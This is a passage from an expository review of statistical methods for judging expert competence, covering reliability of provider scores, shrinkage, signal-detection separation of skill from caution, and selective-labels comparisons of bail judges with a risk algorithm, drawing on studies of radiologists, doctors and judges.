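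Different methods can also give different estimates of reliability from the same data. Nieser and Harris applied 14 methods to records from American veterans' hospitals. One measure was how often staff wrote a safety plan in time for patients newly flagged as at high risk of suicide. Across 141 medical centres, with a median of 116 patients each, the methods gave estimates between 0.78 and 0.88. When they used only a fifth of the patients, a median of 23 per centre, the range was 0.35 to 0.62. For two measures of antidepressant treatment, with a median of 651 patients per centre, all the methods gave values above 0.93. The choice of method therefore matters most when there are few cases, which is also when people most need to know the reliability.

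Some of these methods calculate the noise from each provider's own rate of bad outcomes. If a provider has had none, the calculated noise is zero and the calculated reliability is 1, the maximum, even after only ten cases. Nieser and Harris prefer to split each provider's patients randomly into halves and compare the two sets of scores. They then correct for the smaller samples and average the result over many splits.

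A single figure for a whole group can also mislead. The centres in the suicide measure had between 2 and 626 patients. If 0.79 is right for a centre of median size, the formula gives about 0.95 for the largest centre and 0.06 for the smallest.

Standard formulas can also underestimate noise. In work on anaemia in dialysis patients, Nguyen and colleagues describe two models for the number of times a patient's haemoglobin left the target range. One assumed that these counts vary only as much as they would if the events were random and independent, and flagged 16.2% of 6,188 centres as worse than expected. The other allowed for extra variation and flagged 12.5%.

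Finally, high reliability may result from poor risk adjustment. If the model misses differences in severity, an expert whose patients are consistently sicker gets consistently worse scores. The formula counts this as a real difference between experts, so reliability goes up.

### Fixed effects, random effects and who gets noticed

Fixed-effects models estimate each expert separately, so experts with few cases tend to fill both ends of a ranking. An expert with a true complication rate of 5% has about a 13% chance of having no complications in 40 cases, which would put that expert at the top of the list. Random-effects models shrink estimates toward the average, so experts with few cases stay near it until they have treated more patients. Simple shrinkage can change the ranking only when experts have different numbers of cases. In the worked example, an observed rate of 9% over 100 cases shrinks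 to 5.7%, while an observed rate of 7% over 1,100 cases shrinks to 6.4%, so the second expert now appears worse.

Neither the raw rates nor the shrunken rates show how much experts really differ. *Separating variability in healthcare practice patterns from random error* (Thomas and Schulte, 2018) warns that naive methods either overestimate or underestimate the variation between providers. With 100 cases per expert, the raw rates in the example would have a spread of 2.4 points and the shrunken rates 0.4 points, while the true spread is 1 point.

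Shrinkage reduces the average error across all experts but increases it for the extreme ones. In the example with 100 cases, the shrunken estimate is better unless an expert's true rate is more than about 2.6 points from the average. Only about one expert in 100 is that far out, but those are the experts a hospital most needs to find. *Fixed or Random Effects* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in simulations. This is also why random effects detected fewer of the worse providers in Chen and colleagues' simulations. Shrunken estimates would generally work better for a system that has to weight every expert, and separate estimates would generally work better for one that looks for dangerous outliers.

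Nguyen and colleagues report that fixed-effects estimates become unstable when outcomes are rare, with event rates of 3% to 5%. The instability is greatest for the best providers, whom the models often classify as average. This may not matter to regulators who only look for poor performance, but it would be a problem for a learning system meant to give the best experts more influence.

The choice of model also affects the risk adjustment. Random-effects models normally assume that an expert's quality is unrelated to how sick that expert's patients are. When the best experts get the sickest patients, that assumption fails and the predicted risks for severe cases are too low. Fixed-effects models avoid this bias. He and colleagues show mathematically that the bias is larger when there are few cases per expert and when real differences between experts are small compared with the noise, which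 are also the conditions that make reliability low.

Researchers tested how the choice of model affected the classification of 179 American kidney transplant centres, using data on 27,891 patients and adjusting for 68 patient characteristics. Up to 68 centres (38%) changed their official classification depending on the model. The researchers treat this as a test of sensitivity and do not claim that any one set of classifications is correct.

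One way to correct this bias and still shrink the estimates is to add each centre's average patient characteristics to the random-effects model. *The profile inter-unit reliability* describes another, which is to estimate the effects of patient characteristics with fixed effects, then hold them constant while estimating the provider effects.

### Errors in recorded severity

Errors in case-mix variables make risk adjustment too weak, because a model fitted to unreliable records of severity underestimates its effect. The expert's score then partly reflects how severe the patients' conditions were. According to Nguyen and colleagues, this biases estimates of provider effects in both fixed-effects and random-effects models, and shrinkage compounds the bias in random-effects models.

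Suppose an excellent surgeon would have a complication rate of 3% with ordinary patients, 2 points better than the average of 5%. Her patients are sicker, which adds 2 points, but the records are so poor that the model corrects for only 1 of those points. Her adjusted rate is 4%. With a reliability of 0.5, the estimate shrinks halfway to the average, to 4.5%, which hides three-quarters of her advantage. Incomplete adjustment or shrinkage alone would have hidden half of it.

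Shrinkage makes some of these errors worse but reduces others. An average surgeon with the same patients would have an adjusted rate of 6%, and shrinking it to 5.5% would bring it closer to the surgeon's true rate. Shrinkage does the most damage when the best experts receive the hardest cases, which is common. More cases would weaken the shrinkage, but the excellent surgeon's estimate would settle at 4% instead of 3%.

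### One score or several

A single score also hides uneven competence. If an expert handles two types of case equally often, with complication rates of 3% for one and 7% for the other, the overall rate is 5% and the expert looks average.

Scoring each type of case separately leaves fewer cases for each score. In the worked example, a score based on 1,100 cases has a reliability of 0.7. Splitting those cases evenly over four types and three years leaves about 92 per score and lowers the reliability to 0.16. The loss may be smaller in practice, because experts can differ more on a particular type of case than they do overall, where strengths on some types offset weaknesses on others.

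Pooling has the opposite problem. Mehrotra, Adams and colleagues (2010) found in *Cost Profiles* that cost profiles for whole groups of physicians were more reliable than individual profiles, but poorly predicted how any one physician in the group performed.

Pooling over time involves a similar trade-off. With five years of data instead of three, the share of English surgeons with enough bowel, gullet or stomach operations rises to about a third. But in five years a surgeon may master a new technique or lose some skill, and an improving surgeon can have the same average as a declining one. An analyst can look for such changes by comparing how well scores from two years correlate with how reliable the scores are within each year. If reliability is 0.7 in both years but the scores correlate at only 0.5, true performance correlates at about 0.7, so experts' relative standing has changed.

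Hierarchical models are a compromise between separate and pooled scores. They describe an expert's competence on a type of case as the sum of the average for that type, the expert's general level, and the expert's specific strength or weakness with that type. The model uses data from all the experts to estimate how much of the variation between them is general, and this estimate sets how much an expert's cases of one type count towards their score for another.

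Suppose an expert has treated 100 cases of type A and 1,000 of type B, with the same event rate and spread as before for each type. Scoring each type separately gives a reliability of 0.17 for type A. If competence on the two types were identical, pooling the cases would raise it to 0.7. If half the variation in competence is general and half is specific to the type, a hierarchical model raises it to about 0.29. The 1,000 type B cases then help, but far less than 1,000 more type A cases would.

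Time-varying models treat earlier periods in much the same way, giving old cases less weight when competence tends to change faster. Such change also limits how much old data can help. If true performance correlates at 0.8 between two years, even unlimited data from the earlier year could not give a reliability above 0.64 (0.8 squared) for the later one. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related model that tracks hospital readmissions by time since patients began dialysis. Some dialysis centres were worse than the national norm in some phases of treatment and better in others, which a yearly average would have hidden.

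These models smooth away unusual patterns. An expert who is excellent in general but dangerous with one drug will look good on that drug until there are many cases, and a sudden decline will look like bad luck for a while. To detect sudden changes, Harrison and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring with charts that add up the difference between expected and observed deaths after every operation. These charts show a run of bad results early, but hospitals will also have to review more surgeons who have done nothing wrong.

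## Separating diagnostic skill from caution

More cases make estimates of a clinician's error rates more precise, but they don't show whether her many false alarms come from poor diagnostic skill or a low decision threshold. Her overrides are weak evidence about any patient if her skill is poor, but good evidence if she is merely cautious and the system accounts for that.

### The signal model

The usual way to separate skill from caution is to assume that the expert sees only a noisy sign of each patient's true state. Suppose a reader looks at scans and we represent her impression of each one as a number, called the signal. The signals for healthy patients follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while those for sick patients follow a bell curve of the same width with a higher mean. The curves overlap, so some healthy patients look worse than some sick ones. The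 reader flags every patient whose signal is above her cut-off.

The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is d-prime (d′), a measure of diagnostic skill. A reader with a d-prime of zero is guessing. Moving the cut-off changes how many patients a reader flags but leaves d-prime the same.

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom she clears. A lower cut-off for flagging raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The reader's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) for every possible cut-off. Greater skill raises the whole curve, while greater caution moves the reader along it, towards fewer misses and more false alarms.

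With bell curves of equal width, a single point on the ROC curve is enough to calculate d-prime:

d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 0.99. The table applies the formula to two readers who each see 1,000 patients, 10% of whom are sick.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
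| Sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Specificity | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| d′ | 1.99 | 1.97 |
| Misses among 100 sick patients | 16 | 7 |
| False alarms among 900 healthy patients | 144 | 279 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 71% |

The readers are almost equally skilled, but A's accuracy is 13 points higher. Most of that gap comes from the case mix, because healthy patients outnumber sick ones and B makes more errors on healthy patients. If half the patients were sick, the accuracies would be 84% and 81%.

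Accuracy also weights misses and false alarms equally. B has 9 fewer misses than A and 135 more false alarms, so B's errors do less total harm if a miss is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm (135/9). A flags patients whose risk is above about 10%, which would be the ideal threshold for someone who considers a miss 9 times as bad as a false alarm. B flags those above about 4%, which would be ideal for someone who considers a miss about 24 times as bad.

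Although these readers are equally skilled, a system that learns from them needs more than a single competence weight for each, because A's flags are better evidence than B's but A's clearances are worse. A flag from A raises the chance that a patient is sick from 10% to 37%, while a flag from B raises it only to 25%. A clearance from A lowers the chance from 10% to 2.1%, while a clearance from B lowers it to 1.1%.

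### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) used a signal model to study how radiologists diagnose pneumonia. They started with 5.5 million chest X-rays ordered by emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration between October 1999 and September 2015. After removing repeat X-rays, incomplete records and radiologists with fewer than 100 cases, they had about 4.66 million cases and 3,199 radiologists at 104 sites.

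An X-ray typically goes to whichever radiologist is on call, so assignment is close to random among patients who come to the same site at similar times. Chan and colleagues checked this using 77 characteristics of the patients and the X-ray orders, which strongly predicted whether a patient would be diagnosed with pneumonia but barely predicted how often the assigned radiologist diagnosed it in other patients. Because small imbalances remained, they repeated the main analysis at 44 sites where patients' ages did not differ significantly between radiologists.

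Antibiotics often make it impossible to tell afterwards whether a patient had pneumonia, so the records show the true state only for untreated patients. Chan and colleagues counted a miss when a patient had no pneumonia diagnosis around the time of the X-ray but received one between 12 hours and 10 days later. This measure overlooks patients who went to a hospital outside the system, but the results were similar for patients who relied heavily on the system. The measure also includes patients who developed pneumonia only after the X-ray. The researchers estimated that this happened to 2.6% of patients at risk who did not yet have pneumonia, and corrected for it. They also treated about a third of the X-rays as irrelevant to pneumonia, such as those for a suspected broken rib.

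After these corrections, moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise their chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. The same move across miss rates would raise their chance of a missed diagnosis from 0.2% to 1.8%. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more, with about 29 additional misses for every 100 additional diagnoses, and 34 at the 44 balanced sites. If the radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more patients would have missed fewer.

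Sicker patients are unlikely to explain this result. At the balanced sites, patients' recorded characteristics predicted only about 2 additional misses per 100 additional diagnoses. The researchers also controlled for all 1,024 combinations of ten groups of patient characteristics, and no estimate was close to zero. The radiologists who diagnosed more must have been worse, on average, at telling who had pneumonia, by enough to cancel out the benefit of their caution.

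### Why less skilled readers diagnose more

To estimate skill and caution separately, Chan and colleagues assumed that patients' underlying severity follows a bell curve and that those above a certain point have pneumonia. They estimated this group at 5.1% of patients at risk. Each radiologist sees a signal that correlates with severity, and the correlation, α, measures skill. Each also considers a miss to be c times as bad as a false alarm. The cut-off that minimises the total cost of a radiologist's errors is:

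τ = [ν − √(1 − α²) × z(c / (1 + c))] / α

Here ν is the severity at which pneumonia begins, about 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. The estimated correlation averages 0.85 and ranges from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. The cost ratio averages 6.7 and ranges from 5.6 to 7.9, which corresponds to decision thresholds from about 15% down to 11%.

The formula shows why someone with less skill should often diagnose more. For example, two radiologists at the 10th and 90th percentiles of skill might both consider a miss 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Both would then diagnose pneumonia when they put its risk above 13%. But an X-ray that looks fairly clear leaves the less skilled radiologist with more doubt, so she reaches 13% on weaker signs. At her best cut-off, she diagnoses 11.8% of patients and still misses pneumonia in 1.6%. Her more skilled colleague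 diagnoses 9.4% and misses it in 0.5%.

Her high diagnosis rate is a sensible response to her limited skill, and telling her to match her colleague's rate would make her miss more cases. But lower skill doesn't always justify more diagnoses. A radiologist with almost no skill could do no better than assign every patient the average risk of 5.1%, which is below the 13% threshold, and would therefore diagnose nobody.

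In simulations, giving all radiologists the same skill reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Having them all weigh missed cases against false alarms in the same way reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on the variation in miss rates. Differences in skill therefore explained most of the variation in how often radiologists missed pneumonia.

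Chan and colleagues simulated several policies and measured how much each would close the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis. Requiring every radiologist to use the best common cut-off widened the gap by 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from no effect given the standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Raising the least skilled quarter of radiologists to the 25th percentile of skill closed 5.9% of the gap. Combining the signals of two radiologists closed 35%, but this assumes that their errors are independent, and colleagues at the same hospital may well make the same mistakes.

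### Monotonicity and the assigned expert as an instrument

Economists also use the random assignment of experts to estimate the effects of treatments. If two radiologists see similar patients and one treats more of them, a difference in the patients' outcomes might show the effect of the additional treatment. The assigned expert serves as an instrument, which means that the assignment affects outcomes only by changing who receives treatment. A learning system could use the same method to estimate the value of an action from differences in how often clinicians choose it.

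The method normally relies on monotonicity, the assumption that if one expert treats more patients than another, she treats everyone the other would have treated. This is true if both rank patients in the same order and differ only in their cut-offs, but it fails if they differ in skill. In the example above, the less skilled radiologist treats more patients but misses some whom her colleague would have treated. Moving patients from her colleague to her therefore adds treatment for some and removes it for others.

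The resulting estimate can be absurd. Per 100 patients, the less skilled radiologist makes 2.4 more diagnoses and 1.1 more misses. Dividing the misses by the diagnoses implies that each additional diagnosis causes more than 0.4 additional misses, even though a diagnosed patient can't be a miss. Chan and colleagues' data would similarly imply that giving patients antibiotics makes them more likely to come back with untreated pneumonia.

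They tested monotonicity by estimating how the number of misses changes with each additional diagnosis. Under monotonicity, an additional diagnosis removes one miss if the patient is sick and none if the patient is healthy, so the change must be between −1 and 0. Their estimate was +0.29, which is outside that range. The usual checks had not revealed the problem. They test whether patients of radiologists who diagnose more also receive more diagnoses within each subgroup, such as older patients or those who arrive at night. All 16 versions passed because the violations depended on who really had pneumonia, and none of the recorded characteristics identified those patients well enough.

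Differences in skill are less of a problem when they are unrelated to how often experts treat, because with many experts the method can still estimate a meaningful average effect. But experts who know their own limits adjust their cut-offs, as they should under the formula, so skill and treatment rates will often be related. This is most likely when one type of error is far worse than the other.

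### What the data leave open

Without further assumptions, diagnosis and miss rates can rank only some pairs of experts by skill. Suppose that one radiologist diagnoses 100 of 1,000 patients and misses 20, while another diagnoses 110 of 1,000 similar patients. If the second misses more than 20, she is less skilled, because diagnosing more patients with equal skill can't produce more misses. If she misses fewer than 10, she is more skilled, because 10 additional diagnoses can't prevent more than 10 misses. If she misses between 10 and 20, either could be more skilled. These conclusions also assume that the radiologists' ROC curves don't cross, but they could cross if one radiologist is better at recognising disease and the other at recognising healthy lungs.

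Calculating sensitivity requires the number of patients who were actually sick, which the records don't contain. Without their full model, Chan and colleagues could say only that between 1.5% and 7.4% of patients at risk had pneumonia. A radiologist who missed it in 1% of all patients at risk would have a sensitivity of 33% if 1.5% had pneumonia and 86% if 7.4% did.

Complete outcomes wouldn't remove the need for assumptions either, because each reader's record gives only one point on an ROC curve. For Readers A and B, the rest of each curve comes from assuming bell curves. Without that assumption, we know only that A could flag additional patients at random, which would raise sensitivity to 0.87 by the time specificity fell to 0.69. Choosing those patients by their signals would do at least as well, so A's sensitivity at that specificity is between 0.87 and 1. B's 0.93 is within this range,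 so either reader could be the more skilled. Asking readers to grade their suspicion on a scale would help, because each grade gives another point on the curve.

The cost ratio has a similar problem. A radiologist who overestimates her own skill will choose a different cut-off from one who judges it correctly, and in the data this looks the same as a different view of how bad a miss is. Discussing how bad a miss is won't correct a mistaken belief about skill, so a hospital would need to find out which explanation applies before trying to change anyone's caution.

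### Scans, antibiotics and Caesarean sections

How researchers divide the differences between experts into skill and caution depends partly on what they allow to vary. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) attributed the differences between doctors mainly to thresholds. It studied which emergency patients doctors send for a CT scan to look for a blood clot in the lung. The outcome is visible only for scanned patients, the reverse of the pneumonia data. Across 1.9 million visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for older people, doctors scanned 3.8% of patients and found a clot in 6.9% of the scans.

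The tenth of doctors who scanned least scanned 1.7% of their patients, and the tenth who scanned most scanned 8.2%. Doctors who scanned more found clots in a smaller share of their scans. If they had scanned more because their patients were at higher risk, that share should have been larger, so Abaluck and colleagues concluded that doctors have different thresholds for how high a patient's risk must be before they order a scan. They estimated that the average threshold was 5.6%, with a standard deviation between doctors of 5.4 percentage points.

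A doctor who picks the wrong patients will also find few clots, whatever her threshold. Abaluck and colleagues let the quality of doctors' private information vary in one version of their model, and the results barely changed. But they acknowledge that a doctor with a low threshold is indistinguishable from one who overestimates her patients' risk.

They did find a failure of skill, but doctors shared it. Doctors scanned patients with a history of prostate cancer slightly less often than other patients (3.7% against 3.8%), although 10.2% of those patients' scans found a clot, compared with 6.8% for everyone else. They scanned patients with chronic lung disease more often, although a smaller share of those scans found a clot. Giving such risk factors their proper weight would raise the net benefit of scanning by more than 300%, while eliminating excessive scans would raise it by 60%. Both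 figures depend on assumptions about the costs and benefits of a scan, but the difference is large. A learning system that copied these doctors' choices would also learn to give these risk factors the wrong weight.

*Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2020) allows both skill and caution to vary between doctors. It studies Danish family doctors who decide whether to prescribe antibiotics for suspected urinary infections several days before the laboratory result arrives. For patients whose sample went to a laboratory, the result shows whether bacteria were present, regardless of what the doctor decided. Patients don't see doctors at random, so the paper uses an algorithm's prediction of each laboratory result to adjust for differences between patients. This works only if the predictions are unbiased for each doctor's patients, and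 statistical tests found no evidence of bias for nearly all doctors.

They divided skill into how well doctors use the patient's records and how well they use what they learn in the clinic, such as symptoms and quick urine tests. More than a third of doctors did not use the information in the records. On average, doctors valued the harm that one prescription does by promoting antibiotic resistance at 0.56 of the benefit of curing one patient. By that valuation, prescribing is worthwhile when the chance of a bacterial infection is above 56%. The radiologists' threshold was about 13%, so a level of caution that suits one kind of decision may be badly wrong for another.

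Ribers and Ullrich simulated two ways of reducing antibiotic use by the same amount. One gives doctors the algorithm's predictions, and the other makes them more reluctant to prescribe.

| Change in prescriptions | Better information | More reluctance |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | −25.4% | −25.4% |
| Patients without a bacterial infection | −44.4% | −33.4% |
| Patients with a bacterial infection | −13.2% | −20.0% |

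Better information prevents more needless prescriptions and leaves fewer infections untreated. Someone who looked only at total prescriptions would see no difference between the two policies.

Currie and MacLeod, who separated obstetricians' diagnostic skill from their surgical skill, measured diagnostic skill by how strongly a doctor's decisions follow patients' recorded risk. Using about a million births in New Jersey between 1997 and 2006, they first estimated how suitable each woman was for a Caesarean section from her medical record. They then fitted a separate line for each doctor:

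P(Caesarean) = F(θ × [h + γ])

Here h is the woman's suitability, F turns a number into a probability, γ is the doctor's general inclination to operate and θ is the slope. Suppose two doctors have no general inclination either way, and under typical practice one woman would have a 12% chance of a Caesarean and another an 88% chance. A doctor with a slope of 0.58, near the bottom of the range, would operate on women like the first 24% of the time and women like the second 76% of the time. For a doctor with a slope of 1.49, near the top, the figures would be 5% and 95%.

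Currie and MacLeod measured surgical skill by comparing each doctor's rate of bad outcomes in very high-risk births, 89% of which were by Caesarean, with the rate in very low-risk births, 6% of which were. A one-standard-deviation increase in diagnostic skill lowered the Caesarean rate by 1.6 percentage points in the lower-risk half of women and raised it by 1.9 points in the higher-risk half. The rate of bad outcomes for mother or baby fell by 1.3 points in both halves. The same increase in surgical skill cut bad outcomes by roughly half.

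The slope is a useful measure because it doesn't require outcome data, but it penalises doctors for using information that isn't in the record. In the model, an obstetrician who uses such information has a lower slope than one who follows the record, even if her decisions are better. Currie and MacLeod treat the slope mainly as a measure of skill, partly because other research found that patients' preferences explain little of the variation in treatment. Doctors with steeper slopes have better outcomes, which supports this reading on average, though not for every doctor. A system that weighted clinicians' judgments by slope as a measure of competence would give the most influence to those who follow the record and the least to some who have useful information that the record lacks.

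## Judging overrides when some outcomes are never seen

When a doctor departs from what the record suggests, she may be using information that the record lacks, or she may be making a mistake. Her results ought to show which, but sometimes the outcome is visible only for cases in which she made a particular decision, a problem researchers call selective labels.

The standard example is bail, where the court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing or be arrested again only if the judge releases the defendant before trial. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, give a similar example from medicine, where a doctor decides whether to test a patient for a heart attack and only tested patients can receive the diagnosis. A doctor who tests only the most obvious cases will have a high share of positive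 results, and the heart attacks she misses will not count against her.

Selective labels can reverse a comparison of two experts. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants, and 20 in each group would commit misconduct (miss a hearing or be rearrested) if released.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 90 | 60 |
| Released and commit misconduct (seen) | 13 | 6 |
| Observed misconduct rate | 14.4% | 10.0% |
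| Detained, would have committed misconduct (never seen) | 7 | 14 |
| Detained, would have caused no trouble (never seen) | 3 | 26 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 16 | 32 |
| Algorithm's misconduct rate if it released as many | 15.6% | 6.7% |

Judge B looks better than Judge A on the outcomes the court can see, but she made twice as many wrong decisions. If releasing an offender is more than about 3.3 times as bad as detaining a harmless person, her errors still do less harm than A's.

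We can avoid that argument by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, as in the last row of the table. If the algorithm released 60 defendants, as Judge B did, it would release 4 offenders instead of her 6, and so detain 2 fewer harmless people. It would make fewer errors of both kinds, so it does better than B however she weighs them. Judge A does slightly better than the algorithm would at A's release rate.

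At a fixed release rate, overrides amount to a swap. Suppose B and the algorithm agree on 45 of the 60 releases. B releases 15 other people whom the algorithm would detain, and 4 of them commit misconduct. She detains 15 people whom the algorithm would release, 2 of whom would have committed misconduct. The court sees the 4 cases of misconduct but not the 2 that detention prevented, so it can't tell whether the swap increased or reduced misconduct.

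### Comparing judges with the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) made this comparison with real data in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 62 bail judges who handled 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, earlier arrests and pending charges, then recommends release or detention. The judges released 83% of defendants. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

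For each judge, Angelova and colleagues calculated:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Both rates are shares of the defendants released. A difference above zero means the judge's discretion made decisions less accurate. A judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm but prefers to release fewer of them gets a difference of zero, so the measure captures skill without penalising her for her decision threshold.

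Court records contain judges' misconduct rate but not the algorithm's, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges detained. To estimate the missing rate, the researchers relied on judges' rotating shifts, which assign defendants arrested at similar times to judges more or less at random. Among defendants with risk scores at or below some cut-off, each judge's share should therefore be about equally risky. If one judge released her whole share, the misconduct rate in it would be about what the algorithm would get by releasing everyone up to that cut-off.

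Few judges release everyone, so Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate in a group of defendants against the share of that group the judge released. They then fitted a straight line and read off its value at 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group were released. The estimate was 13.8% for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. They repeated this for a series of cut-offs and joined up the results to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at any judge's release rate.

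The last step corrected for sampling error. With about 600 cases per judge on average, some judges will appear to beat the algorithm by luck. The researchers assumed that the true differences follow a bell curve and calculated each judge's probability of having a true difference above zero. They then averaged these probabilities instead of counting the judges whose measured difference was above zero.

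For example, suppose the true differences average 2.4 points with a standard deviation of 1.9. A judge with a measured difference of −1 and a standard error of 2 seems better than the algorithm, but there is still about a 72% chance that she is worse. The correction for this is shrinkage again, and it substantially raised the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm.

### Most judges did worse, and a few did better

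Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5), or about 15%, higher than it would have been if the algorithm had made the decisions at the judges' own release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and they give the same figures in the version of the study for the *Review of Economic Studies*. They also estimated that 69% did worse than a rule that released the same number of defendants at random.

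The 90% has a standard error of about 6 points, so the share of judges who beat the algorithm could be close to zero or above 20%. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points, so the comparison with random release is much weaker than the comparison with the algorithm.

The comparison with random release also depends on the surprising finding that released defendants had a higher misconduct rate (15.9%) than the rate estimated for all defendants (14.7%). If both figures are right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, so the judges were detaining the safer people. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of 1 percentage point, and because only 17% of defendants were detained, a small error in it produces a large error in the rate for detained defendants. Their true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

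The differences between judges are not just luck, however. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Among the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each half, the correlation between earlier and later performance was 0.64 after allowing for noise.

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the better ones reliably. To describe them as a group, Angelova and colleagues classed a judge as high-skill if the probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. That definition is generous, so the group probably includes some judges who did worse than the algorithm.

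High-skill judges did not have more years of experience than the others, and they overrode the algorithm about as often. Gender, race, political affiliation, having a law degree and having been a prosecutor made no significant difference. Judges who had worked in law enforcement were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group (standard error 11.8). This was the only significant difference, and it could be due to chance, since testing eight characteristics gives about a one-in-three probability that at least one will look significant by luck, if the tests are independent.

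The high-skill judges differed from the others most clearly in how they used private information. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. If the judges had followed these predictions, both groups would have had almost the same misconduct rates, slightly above the algorithm's. The high-skill judges actually did better than the model of their own decisions, and the others did worse. Both groups therefore handled the recorded facts in much the same way, and the gap between them came from their use of information the algorithm didn't have.

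Some of what the low-skill judges added was noise. They were less willing to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They also overreacted when a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rates barely changed. In a survey about setting money bail, low-skill judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, and high-skill judges put more on mental health, drug use and financial resources.

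High-skill judges also attached different conditions to release. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, while the others relied more on money bail. If supervision or treatment prevents some misconduct, part of the high-skill judges' advantage may come from these conditions rather than from better predictions of who was safe to release. In that case, a learning system that attributed the whole advantage to prediction would learn to release the same people without the conditions that reduced misconduct.

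Studies of other experts have also found that many overrides are poor. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires. Hiring has selective labels too, since employers never see how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

They also cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues (2021) of guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences in how much patients benefit from treatment did not justify most of the physicians' departures from the guidelines, and many physicians did no better than chance. As with the obstetricians, a departure made for a good but unrecorded reason would still count against the physician. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because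 they know more.

### Testing the extrapolation and the judges' aims

The estimates for the bail judges depend on a straight line predicting the misconduct rate well at a release rate of 100%. It would predict badly if the last few people whom judges are willing to release are much riskier than the rest. In the example at the start of this section, Judge A's misconduct rate is 14.4% at a release rate of 90%, and Judge B's is 10% at a release rate of 60%. A line through these two points reaches 15.9% at 100%, but the true figure is 20%. An underestimate like this would make the algorithm look better than it is and the judges look worse than they are.

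The real data are less vulnerable to this problem because many judges released a high share of the defendants at most cut-offs, so the line did not have to extend far. Angelova and colleagues also tried a more flexible curve, which put the misconduct rate for all defendants at 13.5% instead of 14.7%. They also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and allowed for every possible outcome among the remaining defendants. In that check, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

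This method needs only a stable average relationship between release rates and misconduct rates across many judges. It does not need monotonicity, the assumption that failed for the radiologists because they differed in skill.

The other assumption is that judges aim only to prevent misconduct. The law in this city allows no other aim, but judges might care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. A judge who worries about violence but not missed hearings would look unskilled on a measure that counts both equally. The researchers repeated the analysis with missed hearings alone, new arrests alone and violent arrests alone, and found similar results each time. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

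The researchers also analysed defendants separately by race, age, education and severity of charge, in case judges wanted to treat some groups more leniently. At least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. Judges did not appear to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since those who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on fairness.

These checks can't rule out aims that vary within the groups. A judge might release a defendant because he has young children at home, even though the law doesn't let her consider that. She would be doing worse than the algorithm by the legal standard, but that wouldn't show that she is bad at predicting misconduct.

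This is a bigger obstacle in medicine, where clinicians have several legitimate aims. A clinician who spares a frail patient a drug with unpleasant side effects will appear to have made a mistake if the system counts only hospital stays. The method would work best for decisions with one agreed, measurable aim.

Angelova and colleagues also compared the judges with a machine-learning model more sophisticated than the city's points system. Misconduct under this model was another 0.4 percentage points lower on average, and the share of judges who did worse than the model rose to 95%.

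### Other ways to handle the missing outcomes

Several other methods for dealing with selective labels make different assumptions and can give very different answers. The table applies four methods to Judges A and B. Each uses only the outcomes the court can see to estimate what share of all defendants would commit misconduct if released. The correct answer is 20%.

| Method | Estimate | Assumption |
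|---|---|---|
| Count only released defendants | 12.7% | Detained defendants are no riskier than released ones |
| Extend a straight line to 100% | 15.9% | Misconduct rates change steadily with release rates |
| Use the judges as an instrument | 23.3% | Judges do not differ in how they use private information about risk |
| Calculate bounds | 13% to 23% | Both judges see similar defendants |

In the third method, the assigned judge is the instrument, as the assigned radiologist was in the pneumonia data. Out of every 100 defendants, Judge A releases 30 more than Judge B, and there are 7 more cases of misconduct among those released. Dividing 7 by 30 gives 23.3%, which would be the misconduct rate for all defendants if the additional 30 were typical.

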